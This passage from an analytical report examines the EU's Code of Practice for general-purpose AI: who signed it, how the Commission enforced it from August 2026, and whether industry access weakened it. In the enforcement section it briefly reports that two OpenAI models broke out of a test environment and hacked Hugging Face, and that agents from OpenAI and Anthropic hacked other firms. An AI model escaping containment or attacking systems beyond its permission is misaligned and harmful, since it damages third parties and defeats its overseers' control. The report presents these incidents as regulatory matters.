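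OpenAI and the French developer Mistral said they would sign the Code. Google joined them but warned that slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could harm European development, according to Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025). Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

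### Enforcement since August 2026

After the text was settled, the critics turned to enforcement. In 2026, researchers, academics and civil-society representatives wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. CERNAI, a University of Pavia research centre whose director signed the letter, says the other signatories include Russell, several MEPs and Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the Code.

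Shortly before the Commission's powers took effect, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, as OpenAI confirmed in July. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, 高 reports, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked companies how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations,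 and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores repeated requests risks a fine.

Most of these questions match the scientists' concerns. Virkkunen mentioned no questions about discrimination or child protection, though she may not have described them all. However, the Commission has opened a channel for downstream firms to report suspected breaches by the providers of the models they build on. A recruitment firm that found age bias in a model could report it there, and the AI Office might then learn of a fault the provider had never looked for.

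The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. Critics still complained in early October about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it, as Uuk (2026) recorded in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

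Euronews reported in mid-October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as summarised in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Lawyers disputed how far the Act applies in such a case. A month later, the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Members of the Act's Advisory Forum had meanwhile elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera, the deputy director of CDT's European branch, as one of their two co-chairs, which gives a leading critic of the third draft a formal advisory role.

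On 4 December, Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that EU investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI were still to come. This suggests that the autumn inquiries had not yet become formal proceedings.

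## Did industry access weaken the Code?

Critics of the third draft also blamed the way the chairs had consulted companies. The most detailed version of this charge is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, published with LobbyControl on 30 April 2025. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. They interviewed participants, some anonymously, and obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. They concluded that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and had used them to get a weaker text. They present strong evidence of unequal access, but much less evidence that this access changed the Code.

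### Who could speak to the chairs

The reported invitation list for the provider workshops included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list also included European companies such as Mistral and the Finnish developer SiloAI. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, they never received the minutes either, although the organisers had promised to share them.

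Everyone else took part through large online meetings. Participants submitted questions on Slido beforehand and voted for one another's. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though sources said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. A small group with a specialised concern therefore needed votes from people who might not share it. In the meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Allies were also hard to find. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

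The European Writers' Council complained privately to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure". Participants had to apply for speaking slots before they had seen the document being discussed, and the third draft arrived nearly a month late and without warning. The Council later published its criticism in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). It had already joined translators' and journalists' associations in a letter of protest in March. Slator reported that the three bodies together represented more than 550,000 authors.

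Civil-society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one on 24 March 2025, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) by BEUC, the European consumer organisation. The workshop took place 13 days after the third draft removed discrimination from the list and six days before written comments closed. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, said the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

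The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said nobody had received "structural favouring" and all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Euronews). The second statement is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend.

Providers may have had even better access in the final weeks. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission, so he may have been well informed, but the article is an opinion piece and does not give its source. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* also criticised a closed-door process with industry.

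Other participants learned of the last changes at an online plenary on 3 July 2025. The next day, a joint letter published by the European Writers' Council (2025) protested that the chairs had deleted the provisions on public transparency because the chairs saw no legal basis for them in the Act. The final text, published six days later, requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety documents where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Late objections from outside industry were therefore sometimes useful.

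### Leaving or staying

Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom organisation, left the process on 2 April. De La Feld (2025) reported in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* that its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. "We have not been heard," he said. Agence Europe reported in *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* that the organisation also objected to the industry's "overwhelming influence".

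Other groups shared some of these complaints but stayed. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might allow the minimum requirements to fall further. A group's decision to stay is therefore poor evidence that it thought the process was fair.

### The case for separate workshops

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act gives providers the leading role in drawing up a code and other stakeholders a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the AI Office's arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Office gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which it was not obliged to do.

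Industry access also had practical benefits. Providers know how long their evaluations take, what their safety teams can do and which rules would expose security measures. They may not discuss these details in front of competitors' customers or a thousand strangers. Without their help, the chairs could easily have written rules that were impossible to follow or easy to evade. But this does not explain why civil society had to wait until the third draft for a workshop, or why the organisers could not circulate minutes with the trade secrets removed.

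In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Providers were indeed outnumbered, making up only 4% of participants at the kick-off. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobby paper in the German parliament's register, similarly complained that the working groups were "led by members of civil society". Most of the chairs in fact came from universities and research institutes, but none represented a provider. However, a company that could question a chair directly had less need for seats in a plenary where nobody could speak freely.

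BEUC praised the chairs' "openness and constructive approach" throughout. This praise deserves some weight because BEUC also found significant shortcomings in the draft in the same paper and had no obvious reason to flatter the chairs. It is also compatible with the complaints about Slido and the missing minutes, which concern how the meetings were organised more than the chairs' willingness to listen.

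### The consultants

The campaign groups made a separate charge about the AI Office's contractors. To support the drafting, the Office had hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Earlier reporting had said that none of Wavestone's clients provided general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft had selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and that Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while working on the Code. Accenture, which sells services with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, had bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included all the large technology companies.

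Insiders said the contractors managed relations with participants, handled communications, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. The contractors did not write the Code, but their work on the comments gave them the most opportunity to affect it, because chairs with hundreds of responses to read might rely on a summary. The investigation does not show that any summary was slanted.

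Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He called them "not illegal" but potentially problematic from a democratic point of view. Much depends on whether the consortium declared its ties and whether the Commission checked them. The Commission had asked bidders to disclose conflicts, but Wavestone would not answer questions about them, and the other two did not respond. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the campaign groups said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions either.

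On 4 June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected both firms. Kroet (2025) noted in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the relevant market.

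No published outcome of the complaint has come to light. It is not among the key cases in the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*, or the three ongoing AI inquiries described in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* in spring 2026. Two of those inquiries are easy to confuse with it. Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported that one followed another Corporate Europe Observatory complaint, about the development of AI standards. The other is about whether the Code lets providers omit energy data that the Act requires. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, it began on 19 February 2026 after a complaint from a Member of the European Parliament.

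The silence says little about whether the charge was justified. The Ombudsman handled 3,490 new complaints in 2025 and opened 492 inquiries.

### A code that companies could refuse

Companies also had influence outside the workshops, because the Code would have been of little use if the main providers had refused to sign it. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. A civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

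Nemitz and Oueslati argued that some in the EU judged the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it, which let those companies bargain for weaker terms by refusing to sign. The political climate strengthened the companies' position. After the AI Act passed, the Commission turned to promising less red tape, which Marcelin and Apraxine describe as a challenge for a Code meant to clarify a law from the previous term. In April 2025, the US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

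But refusing to sign had drawbacks. Non-signatories must prove compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. CCIA Europe, however, claimed on the day the Code was published that signatories would be at a disadvantage compared with companies that stayed out.

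Most of the largest Western providers signed the Code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, and *Regulating AI Agents* counted 24 in March 2026. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include a reason for the drop in signatories.

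xAI appears separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter, a decision it had announced earlier (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It must therefore show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any chapter. Apple and Hugging Face, which were also on the invitation list for the provider workshops, are not among the signatories.

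Google and Microsoft signed even though the final text kept harmful manipulation on the list and required external evaluation, both of which Microsoft had opposed. They might also have signed a Code that listed discrimination, though nobody outside the companies knows what terms they would have refused. The concessions did not win over Meta, which refused to sign.

### Did lobbying remove discrimination from the list?

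The campaign groups' best evidence that industry influenced the text concerns discrimination. In their papers to member states, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The third draft then removed it from the list.

The shared wording suggests that the companies coordinated or both copied from a third party, such as a trade association. It does not show why the chairs made the change. The papers went to national governments, and the investigation does not trace them from there to the chairs. Google and Microsoft may well have made the same request in a provider workshop, but outsiders cannot check this without the minutes.

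The chairs may also have removed discrimination from the list for their own reasons, without any prompting from Google. Their selection criteria of December 2024 repeated the Act's condition that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and applied strictly, that condition could exclude discrimination. But the draft that contained those criteria still listed discrimination, so although the criteria can justify its removal, they do not explain why the chairs changed their minds between December and March.

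Several things could explain the change. The chairs had written the second draft in a hurry, so they may have noticed the conflict only later. The AI Office may have given them different legal advice. The wider pressure for deregulation or the companies' arguments could also have influenced them. If the companies persuaded the chairs on the law, the consultation served part of its purpose. It would still have been unfair that rights groups got their own meeting only after the decision, when it was much harder to reverse.

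The record on other requests does not suggest that companies could dictate the text.

| Issue | What companies wanted | What the chairs did |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Make it optional | Removed it from the list in the third draft |
| Harmful manipulation | Remove it from the list | Kept it |
| External assessment before release | Require it only in narrow circumstances | Made it the default in the third draft and kept it, with exemptions |
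| Copyright checks on datasets from third parties | Avoid a "due diligence" duty | Asked only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain information in the third draft |

These are only some of the requests, and companies did not care equally about all of them. A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to" resistance on copyright. The third draft's weaker copyright terms therefore fit the theory that the heaviest lobbying worked. The draft's tougher rule on external evaluation fits that theory less well, because it came in the same revision that dropped discrimination.

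Industry was dissatisfied with the final text on both subjects. CCIA Europe called the external evaluation rules disproportionate and said the copyright section had become worse, with new requirements for handling complaints and for search engines. A lobby group has reason to protest any outcome, so its complaints alone do not prove that the text is strong. The new copyright requirements are better evidence, because they show that the chairs were still adding duties after the third draft.

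Corporate Europe Observatory was also wrong to say that the second draft introduced the split between mandatory and optional risks. The first draft already separated risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic from others they "may identify". The chairs had therefore adopted the distinction before participants commented on any draft, so it cannot have been a concession to companies' criticism of the first one. The investigators were right that having a lower tier made it easier for lobbyists to ask for discrimination to be moved there.

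### What academic studies add

Academic work has so far done little to settle whether industry access weakened the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* reports concerns that privileged access gave US providers disproportionate influence over the final text, but does not test them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the outcome as a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights. On that account, part of the dispute was between two groups of critics and experts, and others besides companies might have preferred a short list of catastrophic risks.

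Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, call the Code "co-produced with industry" and warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. They compared the final Code with the AI Act and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, sorting passages under eight headings such as who is responsible and what counts as a risk. They found that the Code turns ethical and political questions into documentation and technical tests, and leaves out the environment and the people who label training data.

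Their method can show what the Code emphasises but not who was responsible for it, because they did not study the drafts or the meetings. Some of what they criticise also follows from the Act, which limits the Safety and Security chapter to systemic risks. Their comparison with the 2019 guidelines also makes it harder to blame industry, because the expert group that wrote those guidelines had industry members, yet its text dealt more directly with social and environmental harm. One possible reason is that the guidelines carried no legal consequences, so companies had less to lose from broad language.

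Oleart and Flores Moleón identify a kind of influence that comparing drafts would miss. If companies had already persuaded officials that AI risk is mainly a technical matter, the chairs could have favoured measurable risks without anyone lobbying them to do so. The criteria of December 2024, which favoured risks that researchers can already measure, are consistent with this. But measurability is also an ordinary scientific concern, and at least one of the chairs was a critic of the industry. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the working group on governance, wrote a book on the threat that technology companies pose to democracy, which Oleart and Flores Moleón themselves cite.
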